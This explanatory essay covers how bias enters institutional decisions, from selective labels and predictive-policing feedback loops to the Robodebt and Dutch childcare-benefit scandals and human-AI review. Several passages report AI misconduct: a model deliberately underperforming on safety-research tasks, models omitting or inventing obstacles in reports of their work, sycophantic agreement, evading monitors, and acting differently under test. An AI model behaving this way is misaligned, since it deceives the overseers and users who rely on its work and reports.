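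Leaving out the unopened files would fix this example, because the investigators chose which files to open at random. This fix fails when people choose cases for reasons that are not in the records. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates this with bail. Courts use risk assessments to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime if released, but nobody can observe what a defendant who stays in jail would have done.

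Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants with the same age, charge and criminal record. Sixty have a relative in court who offers them a place to stay, and the judge releases those 60. Six of them (10%) miss their hearing. The judge detains the other 40, of whom 12 (30%) would have missed it. A model trained on the released defendants will estimate everyone's risk at 10%, when the true figure is 18%. If the court relies on that estimate and releases all 100, 18 will miss their hearing instead of the expected 10.

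More data of the same kind would not help. The records don't show how many of the 40 detained defendants would have missed their hearings if released. It could be none or all of them, so the true risk could be anything from 6% to 46%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions for getting a single answer. Among people with the same record, whether the institution learned the outcome must be unrelated to what the outcome was, and every kind of person must have had some chance of having their outcome recorded. The first condition fails in the example of the relative in court.

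Institutions can also learn about the missing cases by comparing decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that a person whom one official turned down might have been accepted by another. If a lenient judge and a strict judge receive similar defendants, the additional people the lenient judge releases show how some of the strict judge's detainees might have behaved. A random sample, like the one DWP takes of low-scored requests, is simpler if an institution has the resources for it.

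### How unequal patrols widen the gap in arrests

When an institution retrains a model on the results of its own decisions, selective labels can create a feedback loop. Suppose people commit 1,000 drug offences a year in each of two districts, North and South, and police learn of an offence only when a patrol sees it. The city has 100 patrols, and each makes two arrests a year wherever it works. For historical reasons, 60 patrols work in North and 40 in South. Every year the police retrain a model on the previous year's arrests and move ten patrols to whichever district it ranks higher.

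| Year | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Arrests in North | Arrests in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | 70 | 30 | 140 | 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 160 | 40 |
| 4 | 90 | 10 | 180 | 20 |

By the fourth year, police make nine times as many arrests in North as in South, though both districts have the same number of offences. Checking the forecasts against the arrests would not expose the error, because every year the model predicts more arrests in North and police make more arrests there.

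Much of the bias here comes from the rule for moving patrols. Simulations of predictive policing often use ranking rules like this. In *FairSense* (2025), for example, police send more officers to the 50 locations with the highest predicted crime. Semsar and colleagues describe a study by Chapman and colleagues that simulated PredPol on crimes scattered uniformly at random, with police going to the ten top-ranked areas. Hot spots appeared within 48 simulated days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback.

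If the police instead allocate patrols in proportion to arrests, North's larger share persists but does not grow. North had 60% of the arrests, so it gets 60% of the patrols and then has 60% of the arrests again.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved a version of this result with a model of one officer and two areas. In the model, an urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in one area and a black ball for each crime recorded in the other. Each day someone draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

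When the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols sent to the red area follows a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With 6 red and 4 black, the share averages 60% but typically ends up about 15 percentage points above or below that. With 600 and 400, it typically ends up within about 1.5 points. A large set of biased records therefore keeps patrols close to the original split, while a small set leaves the split mostly to chance. Neither outcome reflects the equal crime rates.

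When the rates are unequal, the loop does run away. If an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols, but how quickly depends on which records the model is retrained on. If each retraining uses only the latest round of arrests, the odds of a patrol going to the second area grow by a factor of 1.1 each time, so its share of patrols rises from 50% to 72% after ten rounds and 91% after 24. If the model instead keeps every old record and starts with 100 from each area, the police would have to record about 14,000 crimes before that share reached 60%.

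Reports from residents can stop the loop, because they do not depend on where the patrols are. Suppose residents of North and South each report 100 offences a year, and the police allocate patrols in proportion to arrests and reports combined. In the first year, North has 220 arrests and reports and South has 180, so North's share of patrols falls from 60% to 55%. The next year it falls to 52.5%, and the gap between the districts keeps halving. This works only if people in both districts are equally willing to report. If residents of North report 120 offences and residents of South report 80, the patrols stay split 60 to 40.

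Reports from residents also help when the crime rates differ. For the areas with rates of 10% and 11%, giving arrests and reports equal weight in Ensign and colleagues' formula sends 53.6% of patrols to the area with the higher rate, close to its true 52.4% share of crime. In their simulations of PredPol itself, however, the program seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

Another remedy is to count arrests per patrol. In the fourth year of the example, North has 180 arrests from 90 patrols and South has 20 from 10, which is two per patrol in both. Ensign and colleagues achieve the same thing by randomly discarding records, with a higher chance for those from heavily patrolled areas. If the police discard 90% of North's 180 arrests and 10% of South's 20, they keep 18 from each. Both methods assume that a patrol is equally likely to detect an offence in either area. If officers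 in North stop and search more people per patrol, the corrected figures will still make North look worse.

The loop also has limits that the example leaves out. Ninety patrols may start to run out of offences to find, or may deter people from committing them, and arrests in North will then rise more slowly than patrols.

The real-world evidence is less alarming than the simulations. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used arrest data from a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which human analysts chose 20 hot spots on some days and an algorithm chose them on others. According to Semsar and colleagues, the study found no evidence that the algorithm led to racially biased arrests. However, the trial compared the algorithm with analysts who may have shared its bias, and it did not test the effects of long-term use.

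Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore. Predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased than traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. But its bias grew faster, so it might not stay less biased. In some versions of the simulation, the bias led to too many patrols in White neighbourhoods, whereas most earlier studies had found the opposite. A police force would have to check its own data to know the direction of the bias.

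The people a model makes predictions about can also change the data by adapting to its decisions, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes as an "adversarial" feedback loop. If fraudsters learn that a benefits model flags claims with no previous address, they will invent one, and the claims that still lack one will mostly be honest.

### Language models that agree too readily

Developers train a language model on a vast amount of text, then adjust it, partly using people's ratings of its answers. A caseworker might ask a model to summarise a file, explain a regulation or assess whether the evidence supports refusing a claim. The model's advice can be biased even when everything in the file is accurate.

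Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. It can come from the human ratings used in training, because people often prefer answers that agree with them, and training on those ratings makes agreement more likely. A caseworker who writes "I think she's hiding income, does the file support that?" may get a different answer from one who asks "Is there evidence of undeclared income?" One test is to give the model the same file with opposite opinions from the user and count how often its conclusion changes.

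Even mild sycophancy makes a second opinion much less useful. Suppose a caseworker and an adviser are each right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, and make their mistakes independently. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. That figure drops to 86% if the adviser repeats the caseworker's view in half of all cases, and to 80%, no better than the caseworker alone, if the adviser always repeats it. The caseworker would see more agreement and probably feel more confident.

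In August 2025, in its findings from a joint evaluation with Anthropic, OpenAI reported that its newly released GPT-5 was substantially better than earlier models on sycophancy and false statements. An institution still needs to test the model it uses on its own questions, because the way staff phrase them affects the answers.

### Wording, order and moral leanings

A framing effect is a change in the answer caused by a change in wording that leaves the facts the same. OpenAI measured one in its GPT-6 Astra model in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the work was described as research on making AI safe, and about 16% when it was described as research on making AI more capable. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap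 by half. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no such gap.

These were difficult coding tasks, so we can't infer from the percentages how much framing would affect advice on a benefits claim. But the design would work well in an office, where staff could submit the same file as a "fraud check" and as an "entitlement check" and compare the results.

The order of information can also affect a model's choices. Suppose a manager asks a model to choose between pairs of equally good job applicants, and it picks the one listed first 60% of the time. If the order is random, this adds noise but favours nobody. If the software lists applicants alphabetically, it puts people whose surnames come late in the alphabet at a disadvantage. The manager can detect this tendency by running each comparison again with the applicants in the opposite order.

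Many institutional decisions also involve a moral choice that the facts do not settle. A social worker must weigh the harm of leaving a child in a dangerous home against the harm of taking the child away, and an official in a military crisis must weigh the risks of retaliating against those of waiting. Training can bias a model towards intervention or restraint, or towards escalating a conflict or calming it down. The advice may be well argued either way, so people can detect this bias only by running many such cases through the model and comparing its choices with those of experienced people.

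A model's moral leanings can also affect the quality of its work when it doesn't refuse a task. In OpenAI's tests, the reasoning Astra wrote out before acting often contained a brief ethical doubt, but seldom an explicit decision to do worse. One of the researchers, Marcus Williams, suggested that the model treated the tasks as dubious without openly refusing them. If it had refused openly, the researchers would at least have known there was a problem.

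### False statements and missing ones

Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as truths, which developers call hallucination. An assistant might cite a regulation that does not exist, in the right format and with a believable number. A caseworker who suspects the error can look up the regulation, but fluency makes such errors hard to notice. The workers checking greenhouse gas figures were much worse at catching plausible mistakes than typing errors. Hallucination still concerns developers, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, includes a hallucination test on cases flagged by users.

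Omissions are harder to check than statements. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model was less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, both models left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes both as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". They performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, and OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding tool, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions.

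Suppose a caseworker asks an assistant to check a claimant's payslips, bank statements and tenancy agreement for undeclared income. The bank statements will not open. The assistant truthfully reports that it found no undeclared income, but does not mention that it could not read the statements. The caseworker can compare each sentence of the report with the file and find nothing wrong. To notice the omission, they would need a list of everything the assistant should have checked, and would have to ask for evidence that it had checked each item.

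When an assistant's report mentions no obstacle, how much a reviewer can infer from that depends on how often the assistant mentions the obstacles that exist. If one file in ten has an obstacle and the assistant mentions 90% of them, about one in 90 of the reports that mention no obstacle is for a file that has one. If it mentions only half, the figure is about one in 19. A report that mentions no obstacle looks the same in both cases.

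Automated checks can miss these failures too. OpenAI's monitoring systems did not flag most of the sessions in which GPT-6 Astra invented obstacles or abandoned working solutions. Testing before release is also becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. The rate of omission measured in tests may therefore differ from the rate in an office.

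### One model, the same mistake everywhere

People make different mistakes, while copies of a model tend to make the same one. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims a year from people who are paid every four weeks instead of monthly, which makes their annual income easy to miscalculate. If 20 caseworkers share these claims and each gets 5% of theirs wrong, the office makes about 50 mistakes, scattered among different people. Some caseworkers will notice the problem and warn the others.

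Now suppose that all 20 rely on one model, which has a 5% chance of having a flaw that affects this kind of claim. The expected number of mistakes is still 50, but the office will make either none or 1,000. The flaw would affect every four-weekly worker in the same direction, and no caseworker would see a colleague reach a different answer.

The same problem weakens the checks institutions rely on. If a supervisor uses the same model to review a refusal, or a tribunal uses it to summarise the appeal, the model may repeat the original error, and the agreement will look like independent confirmation. Buying a second product may not help if both products use the same underlying model.

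Using one model also makes past errors harder to find. The method in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* works because officials decide differently, so one may accept an applicant another would reject. If all of them follow the same model, nobody accepts the applicants it wrongly rejects, and the institution never collects the outcomes that would reveal the mistakes.

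## How do an organisation's rules and working conditions cause bias?

Decisions can be biased even when the model is accurate and the staff are careful. Managers choose how suspicious a claim must look before anyone checks it, how long a caseworker has for each file, and what happens to a claim when time runs out. Any of these choices can make errors in one direction more likely. Official inquiries have documented the results in two welfare scandals. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded repayment of debts that many people did not owe, and the Dutch tax authority pushed families into years of poverty over minor paperwork errors.

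### How the cost of errors sets the threshold

The invented benefits office checks any claim with a fraud probability above 0.60. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive (acting against an honest claimant) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (missing a fraud). If a claim has probability *p* of being fraudulent, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

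*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP.

Adding *p* × C_FP to both sides gives *p* × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so the office should act when

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If wrongly acting against an honest person is as bad as missing a fraud, the threshold is 0.50. A threshold of 0.60 implies that it is one and a half times as bad.

Suppose a missed fraud costs £270. One manager counts only staff time as the cost of checking an honest claim and puts it at £30, so the threshold is 30/300, or 0.10. Another manager also counts what three weeks without money does to the claimant, such as rent arrears and expensive loans, and puts the cost at £630. That threshold is 630/900, or 0.70. Both use the same model on the same 10,000 claims:

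| Model's score | Claims | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8,000 | 80 | 7,920 |
| 0.06 | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |
| 0.20 | 600 | 120 | 480 |
| 0.50 | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 90 | 10 |

With a threshold of 0.10, the office checks 640 honest people and misses 140 frauds. With a threshold of 0.70, it checks 10 honest people and misses 410 frauds. The model is accurate in both cases because the share of fraudulent claims at each score equals the score. The managers determined the error rates before any caseworker saw a file, by choosing a threshold based on their views of harm.

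The formula leaves out the cost of correct decisions. Checking a real fraudster also takes £30 of staff time, and including this would raise the first manager's threshold slightly, to 0.11. Different actions also need different thresholds, because asking for one more payslip harms an honest claimant much less than stopping their payments. Similarly, a judge using a risk score should need more certainty to detain someone than to make them report to a police station.

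The result also depends on whose losses the office counts. O'Sullivan (2026) writes in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* that in the Dutch scandal the state benefited when its accusations were right, while the people accused bore all the harm from wrong ones. An office that ignores harm to claimants sets C_FP close to zero and, by its own reckoning, should then act on almost any suspicion.

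### Caseloads, defaults and the effort of overriding

If the office has too few staff, the threshold may depend on how many files they have time to check rather than on the manager's view of costs. The first manager's threshold sends 1,000 files to be checked. If staff have time for only 400, they can check only the claims that score 0.50 or more.

The manager could instead keep the threshold and allow ten minutes per file. Suppose payslips from one regular job take five minutes to check and payslips from four casual jobs take twenty. Caseworkers will finish the files of people with regular jobs but not those of casual workers. What happens to casual workers then depends on the default outcome for a claim that nobody decides. If the default is to refuse, honest casual workers lose their money though no one has found anything wrong. If the default is to pay, the office will miss more fraud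 among people with complicated paperwork. More careful staff would not solve this, because a caseworker who spends twenty minutes on one file has no time for the next. Officers who approve military target lists under time pressure can face a similar problem.

The effort needed to override the software can have the same effect. Suppose refusing a flagged claim takes one minute and paying it, with the written justification, takes eleven. A caseworker who must decide 60 flagged claims in a seven-hour day can pay at most 36. At the 0.10 threshold, 64% of flagged claimants are honest, or about 38 of the 60. So the caseworker must wrongly refuse about two people a day, even if they recognise every honest claimant instantly.

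### Unequal blame

Staff also consider how a mistake will affect them. Suppose auditors name any caseworker who overrides a flag and pays a fraudster, but seldom blame one who refuses an honest claimant. If the caseworker minds the first mistake nine times as much as the second, they will refuse a claim once they think the probability of fraud is above 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, whatever the official threshold is. The office will then refuse far more honest people than its written policy implies. If staff mainly fear complaints from claimants, they will instead approve too many doubtful claims.

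Managers may not notice the gap, because each refusal looks like the caseworker's own judgement and agrees with the software. To detect it, they could ask staff to judge some old files whose correct outcome is known, tell them these decisions won't be audited, and compare the refusal rates.

### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services had long compared the income that benefit recipients declared with the income that their employers reported to the tax office. According to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), staff before Robodebt reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under the scheme, the department planned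 to process 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. That would have taken staff 43 years at the earlier rate, so the department designed a process that needed as few staff as possible.

The department told recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. It then treated the recipient as overpaid in any fortnight when this average was too high for the benefit they had received. The department demanded the money back and could add a 10% penalty.

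Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, she appears to have been overpaid A$425 for each fortnight on benefits. Her supposed debt is A$5,525, or more than A$6,000 with the penalty, though she owes nothing.

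Averaging income over the year gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It is biased against people who claim between jobs, because they earn less while claiming than their average for the year. Successive governments had encouraged recipients to take irregular work. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* counts more than 20 changes to social security law since 1980 meant to encourage part-time and casual jobs.

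The default made this error common. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. The department sent letters to old addresses and deliberately left out the compliance division's phone number. It also asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, though its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to calculate the debts of 99,404 recipients, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

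When someone paid a debt they did not owe, the department recorded a saving. C_FP was therefore negative in the formula, and acting looked worthwhile however unlikely a real debt was. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. It eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts.

### A simple rule, not machine learning

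Robodebt averaged income with a simple rule that divided a sum of money by a number of fortnights. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes three kinds of automation: software that applies rules people have already written, models that imitate people's past judgements, and models that learn from data to predict an outcome. Robodebt was the first kind, in which machine learning "has no obvious role". No AI system took part, so strictly speaking it was not a joint human and AI judgement.

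An organisation can produce biased decisions on a huge scale without a biased model. Robodebt had no training data to correct, and a more sophisticated system would have caused similar harm if it had also treated a recipient's failure to reply as proof of a debt. A law that covered only machine learning would not have applied to it. The harm also did not depend on the system being too complex to understand, since anyone with a recipient's payslips and a calculator could have shown that a debt was wrong.

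The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government tell people when it uses automation to make decisions, give them a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts examine the rules. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summarised the report's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The Dutch scandal suggests that a human in the loop would not have been enough.

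### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which has paid parents a childcare allowance since 2005, used a risk model to score applications. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model scored the risk that an application was inaccurate, a broader category than fraud. Staff had to review the applications the model picked out, but Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that they were not told why the score was high. They had to look for an unspecified problem in a file that the system had already marked as suspicious.

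The Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way from at least March 2016 to October 2018. But the tax authority's own rules determined what happened to parents once staff found an error. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, describes an "all or nothing" approach in which the tax authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance if parents had not paid their full share of the costs or a signature was missing.

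Suppose a family received €12,000 in allowances, should have paid €1,000 itself, and paid only €900. Reclaiming the missing contribution would cost the family €100, but under "all or nothing" it owed the full €12,000, normally in 24 monthly instalments of €500. Even a perfect model and a careful caseworker would have found the missing €100 and still produced a demand for €12,000. Parents on the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they generally faced the largest demands.

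The law did not clearly require this. In 2009, the state's lawyer advised the tax authority that it could reduce the allowance instead and assess each case on its merits, but called the strict approach "arguable". The tax authority chose the strict approach, and the highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019.

The tax authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents when it suspected their childcare provider of fraud, before it had investigated them individually. Senior officials described this as an "80% wrong/20% correct" approach, but the inquiry found no figures to support the ratio. Even if the ratio had been accurate, under the threshold formula, acting at a probability of 0.80 makes sense only if harming an innocent family is less than four times as bad as continuing to pay a family that is in the wrong. Being "in the wrong" could mean a missing signature,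 while innocent families found it almost impossible to get decisions reversed and could lose their cars or homes. If only half of the parents had been in the wrong, stopping payments would have made sense only if harming an innocent family was less bad than continuing to pay one in the wrong.

The tax authority had a financial reason to keep looking for errors. In 2013, its benefits department received €25 million for extra checks on condition that it recouped this sum every year by reducing incorrect payments, an arrangement that lasted until 2019. Recouping €25 million from families like the one in the example would take about 2,100 demands for €12,000, or 250,000 demands for €100. *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), the report of a second inquiry, concluded that such arrangements gave officials an incentive to look for more fraud "even where none existed".

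Staff were also under political pressure. In 2013, after a Bulgarian gang used fake addresses to obtain benefits, the responsible minister and senior managers told staff in person to tackle fraud more vigorously. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, later acknowledged that the government's emphasis on toughness may have made officials feel they could cross boundaries. This pressure fits the idea that staff feared missing a fraud more than accusing an innocent parent, but it does not show how individual caseworkers weighed the two errors.

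### Corrections that do not spread

An organisation may correct an error in one database but leave copies of it in others. Suppose a benefits office wrongly marks 200 people a year as suspected fraudsters, and 150 of them later clear their names. A housing office automatically receives the marks but not the corrections. After five years, the benefits office has 250 people wrongly marked and the housing office has 1,000, and every one of these errors counts against the claimant.

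The Dutch tax authority kept a blacklist of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters. For over six years, people "were often wrongly labeled as fraudsters", the head of the data protection authority said (AP, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). According to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*, an anonymous tip from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on the list, and nobody could ever get off it. The tax authority was fined €3.7 million, including €750,000 for keeping incorrect and obsolete information (European Data Protection Board, *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*). The second parliamentary inquiry found that sharing unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores had made the harm worse.

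In Robodebt, some members of the tribunal that heard appeals cancelled debts because income averaging could not prove that a debt existed. The department corrected those people's cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients could not easily use them. The software also counted some earnings twice when it failed to match employers' names.

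### Lost skills and checks that nobody made

Deskilling means losing an ability through lack of practice. Suppose caseworkers used to assess 20 irregular incomes a week, and software now handles all but one. After two years, a new caseworker will have assessed about 100 such incomes, compared with about 2,000 before the software. Those 100 will also be the hardest, since the software could not resolve them. Someone who can't work out the right figure will tend to accept the software's figure, so any bias in the software will carry over into the office's decisions.

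The inquiries provide little evidence that automation eroded staff skills. When Robodebt's online system failed, the department had to bring in many temporary staff, which shows a shortage of people but not necessarily of skill. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later Australian investigation, found "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that developed the scheme. But automation cannot have caused that ignorance, because the branch already had it when it designed the software.

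An office can also rely on checks that its software supplier never agreed to make. A manager may assume that the supplier has tested a model for bias, when the contract only requires the model to return a score within two seconds. If the supplier assumes that the office will test the model, because only the office has the claimants' records, then nobody tests it, even though both may be acting reasonably.

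Something similar happened within the Australian government, though without a supplier. The cabinet committee that approved Robodebt in 2015 held meetings of four to six hours over about six to eight weeks. Robodebt was in one of 51 proposals from a single portfolio. Ministers worked from summaries, seldom looked at the attached documents, and relied on departments to have checked whether a proposal needed new legislation. The branch that developed the scheme had not properly consulted its department's lawyers. The commission concluded that, with competent independent legal advice, the scheme would very likely not have been approved unless the law was changed.

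Later checks also gave false reassurance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported in 2017 that the scheme's rules matched the legal requirements. Ministers cited this report as proof that the scheme was lawful, though the Ombudsman had decided not to question whether the law allowed averaging. The government also hired the consultancy PwC to help fix the scheme, but never took delivery of PwC's critical report.

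Robodebt involved deliberate deception as well as a badly designed process. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people, cleared four, and found that two former senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department about the use of averaging, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission said the main factors behind the first official's conduct included a rushed timetable and unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver.

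### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, though they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

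One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and a misleading reading from another tank led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Yet managers had known about problems with the plant's filters for weeks, and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that blaming them alone obscures the role of the designers, managers and regulators who shaped those actions.

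In the benefits office, the caseworker who signs each refusal could easily become a moral crumple zone. The caseworker did not set the threshold, the ten-minute limit or the default. If the office responds to a scandal by disciplining the caseworker, all three stay in place, and the remaining staff learn to protect themselves by following the software.

In the two welfare scandals, claimants took much of the blame at first. The Australian department added its penalty because it assumed that a recipient with an averaged debt had failed to report income, and the Dutch tax authority treated parents who made mistakes as fraudsters. The inquiries later held senior officials, ministers, parliament and the courts responsible. Blame does not always stay with the people who have the least control, but in these cases it took years and several official investigations to shift it.

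### Bias before algorithms

Welfare offices were subject to bias before they used software. Two caseworkers with the same discretion can treat identical claimants differently, and one caseworker can consistently favour people who seem respectable. According to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, bureaucratic rules arose partly to limit such arbitrary judgements. Applying a written rule by computer limits them further, because identical cases get the same result.

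Much of the Dutch scandal came from human decisions and written rules. The tax authority adopted "all or nothing" in 2009, before the stricter computerised checks of 2013. As early as 2004, the government had rejected a hardship clause for exceptional cases because it thought the benefits office should operate like a machine. Staff also denied parents an affordable repayment plan if they judged that the parents had acted with malice or gross negligence. They refused about two-thirds of applications on these grounds, often without a second person reviewing the decision. A common reason was that parents had reported the end of their childcare late.

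Workload rules also shaped Australian decisions before Robodebt. Staff had time for only about 20,000 reviews a year, so they concentrated on the largest discrepancies, and people with small overpayments were much less likely to have to repay them. Staff already used income averaging, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement.

Automation greatly increased the number of people such rules could harm. In September 2016, the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, the number of files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. Its staff could no longer notice a mistake in one case before the software had repeated it in thousands of others. The royal commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, called the system "extremely rigid" because the coded rules would stay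 in place until people changed them. But a single decision in November 2019 stopped the department from raising debts by averaging alone. Managers can't remove a prejudice shared by hundreds of caseworkers by changing a single rule.

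## When do human and AI biases add up, and when do they cancel out?

Institutions often rely on a reviewer to catch an AI system's mistakes. The reviewer may catch them, miss them or add new ones biased in the same direction. Much depends on whether the reviewer has relevant information that the system lacks.

### Three reviewers in a fraud office

Suppose a fraud office receives 10,000 files, of which 200 (2%) are fraudulent. A model flags 90% of the fraudulent files and 5% of the honest ones. This produces 180 correct flags and 490 false ones, so about 27% of the flags are correct. A reviewer then upholds or clears each of the 670 flags.

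Ana checks files using information the model does not have, such as recent payslips and phone calls to employers. She clears 80% of the false flags and upholds 95% of the true ones. Ben mostly defers to the model, so he clears only 20% of the false flags and upholds 98% of the true ones. Carol is as careful as Ana, but half of the false flags come from an out-of-date payroll database, and she checks those files against the same database. She sees the same outdated wage the model used, so she clears none of those flags.

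| | Frauds upheld | Honest files upheld | Upheld flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Ana (independent information) | 171 | 98 | 64% |
| Ben (defers) | 176 | 392 | 31% |
| Carol (shares a faulty record) | 171 | 294 | 37% |

Carol works as hard as Ana but accuses three times as many honest people. A careful review clears fewer false flags when the reviewer relies on the same record that produced them. If a share *s* of the false flags comes from such a record, a reviewer as careful as Ana clears 0.8 × (1 − *s*) of all the false flags. When *s* is 0.75, that is 20%, no better than Ben, who barely checks.

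A second reviewer would not solve Carol's problem. If a colleague as careful as Ana rechecked the files Ana upheld and made mistakes independently of hers, the number of honest people accused would fall from 98 to about 20. If the colleague instead rechecked Carol's files against the same payroll database, the number would fall only from 294 to about 255.

Carol's errors are also more one-sided than Ana's. Of the honest people Carol accuses, 83% have an out-of-date payroll record, probably because they recently lost a job, compared with 50% of those Ana accuses. Yet Carol overrules the model on 31% of flagged files, which could easily convince a manager that her review is a strong safeguard.

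Survey researchers use the term "dependent verification" for checking an answer that someone has already supplied. Beck and colleagues apply the idea to AI suggestions, citing evidence that the errors left after people review suggested labels are more systematic and less random than the errors people make working alone.

None of the three reviewers can find the 20 frauds that the model missed, because they see only flagged files. Those frauds are among the 9,330 unflagged files, so a random sample of 500 of these would include about one.

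### Biases that multiply

When a model and a reviewer are biased against the same group, their biases multiply. Suppose the model wrongly flags 8% of honest claimants from one housing estate and 4% of others. The reviewer, showing selective adherence, upholds 40% of the false flags from the estate and 20% of the rest. The office then wrongly accuses 3.2% of honest claimants from the estate and 0.8% of others. Each bias doubles the estate's rate relative to elsewhere, so together they make it four times as high.

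If the reviewer leans the other way and upholds 20% of the false flags from the estate and 40% of the others, the office wrongly accuses 1.6% of each group. The biases cancel out only because they happen to be the same size. If developers then fixed the model so that it wrongly flagged 4% of each group, the office would accuse honest people from elsewhere twice as often as honest people from the estate.

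### How people learned a bias from an AI system

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether a small human bias grows when it passes through an AI system and back to people. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on these answers classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

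The model exaggerated the bias because the participants' answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct answers and switched 3% of them to introduce a bias, it reproduced the 3-point bias exactly. When they trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. Random answers contain no pattern to learn, so always giving the more common one matches the most answers. The participants were right only 63% of the time, so the model could match more of their answers by favouring the more common one when the faces were ambiguous. A fraud model trained on inconsistent decisions could exaggerate a slight tendency to refuse claims in the same way.

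Another 50 people did the task with the biased model. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs, which they did in 33% of the cases where the model disagreed. Before working with the model, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over 300 trials with it, the share of "more sad" among their initial answers rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last. Asking people to commit to an answer first may protect them from anchoring on one piece of advice, but it did not stop them from picking up the model's bias.

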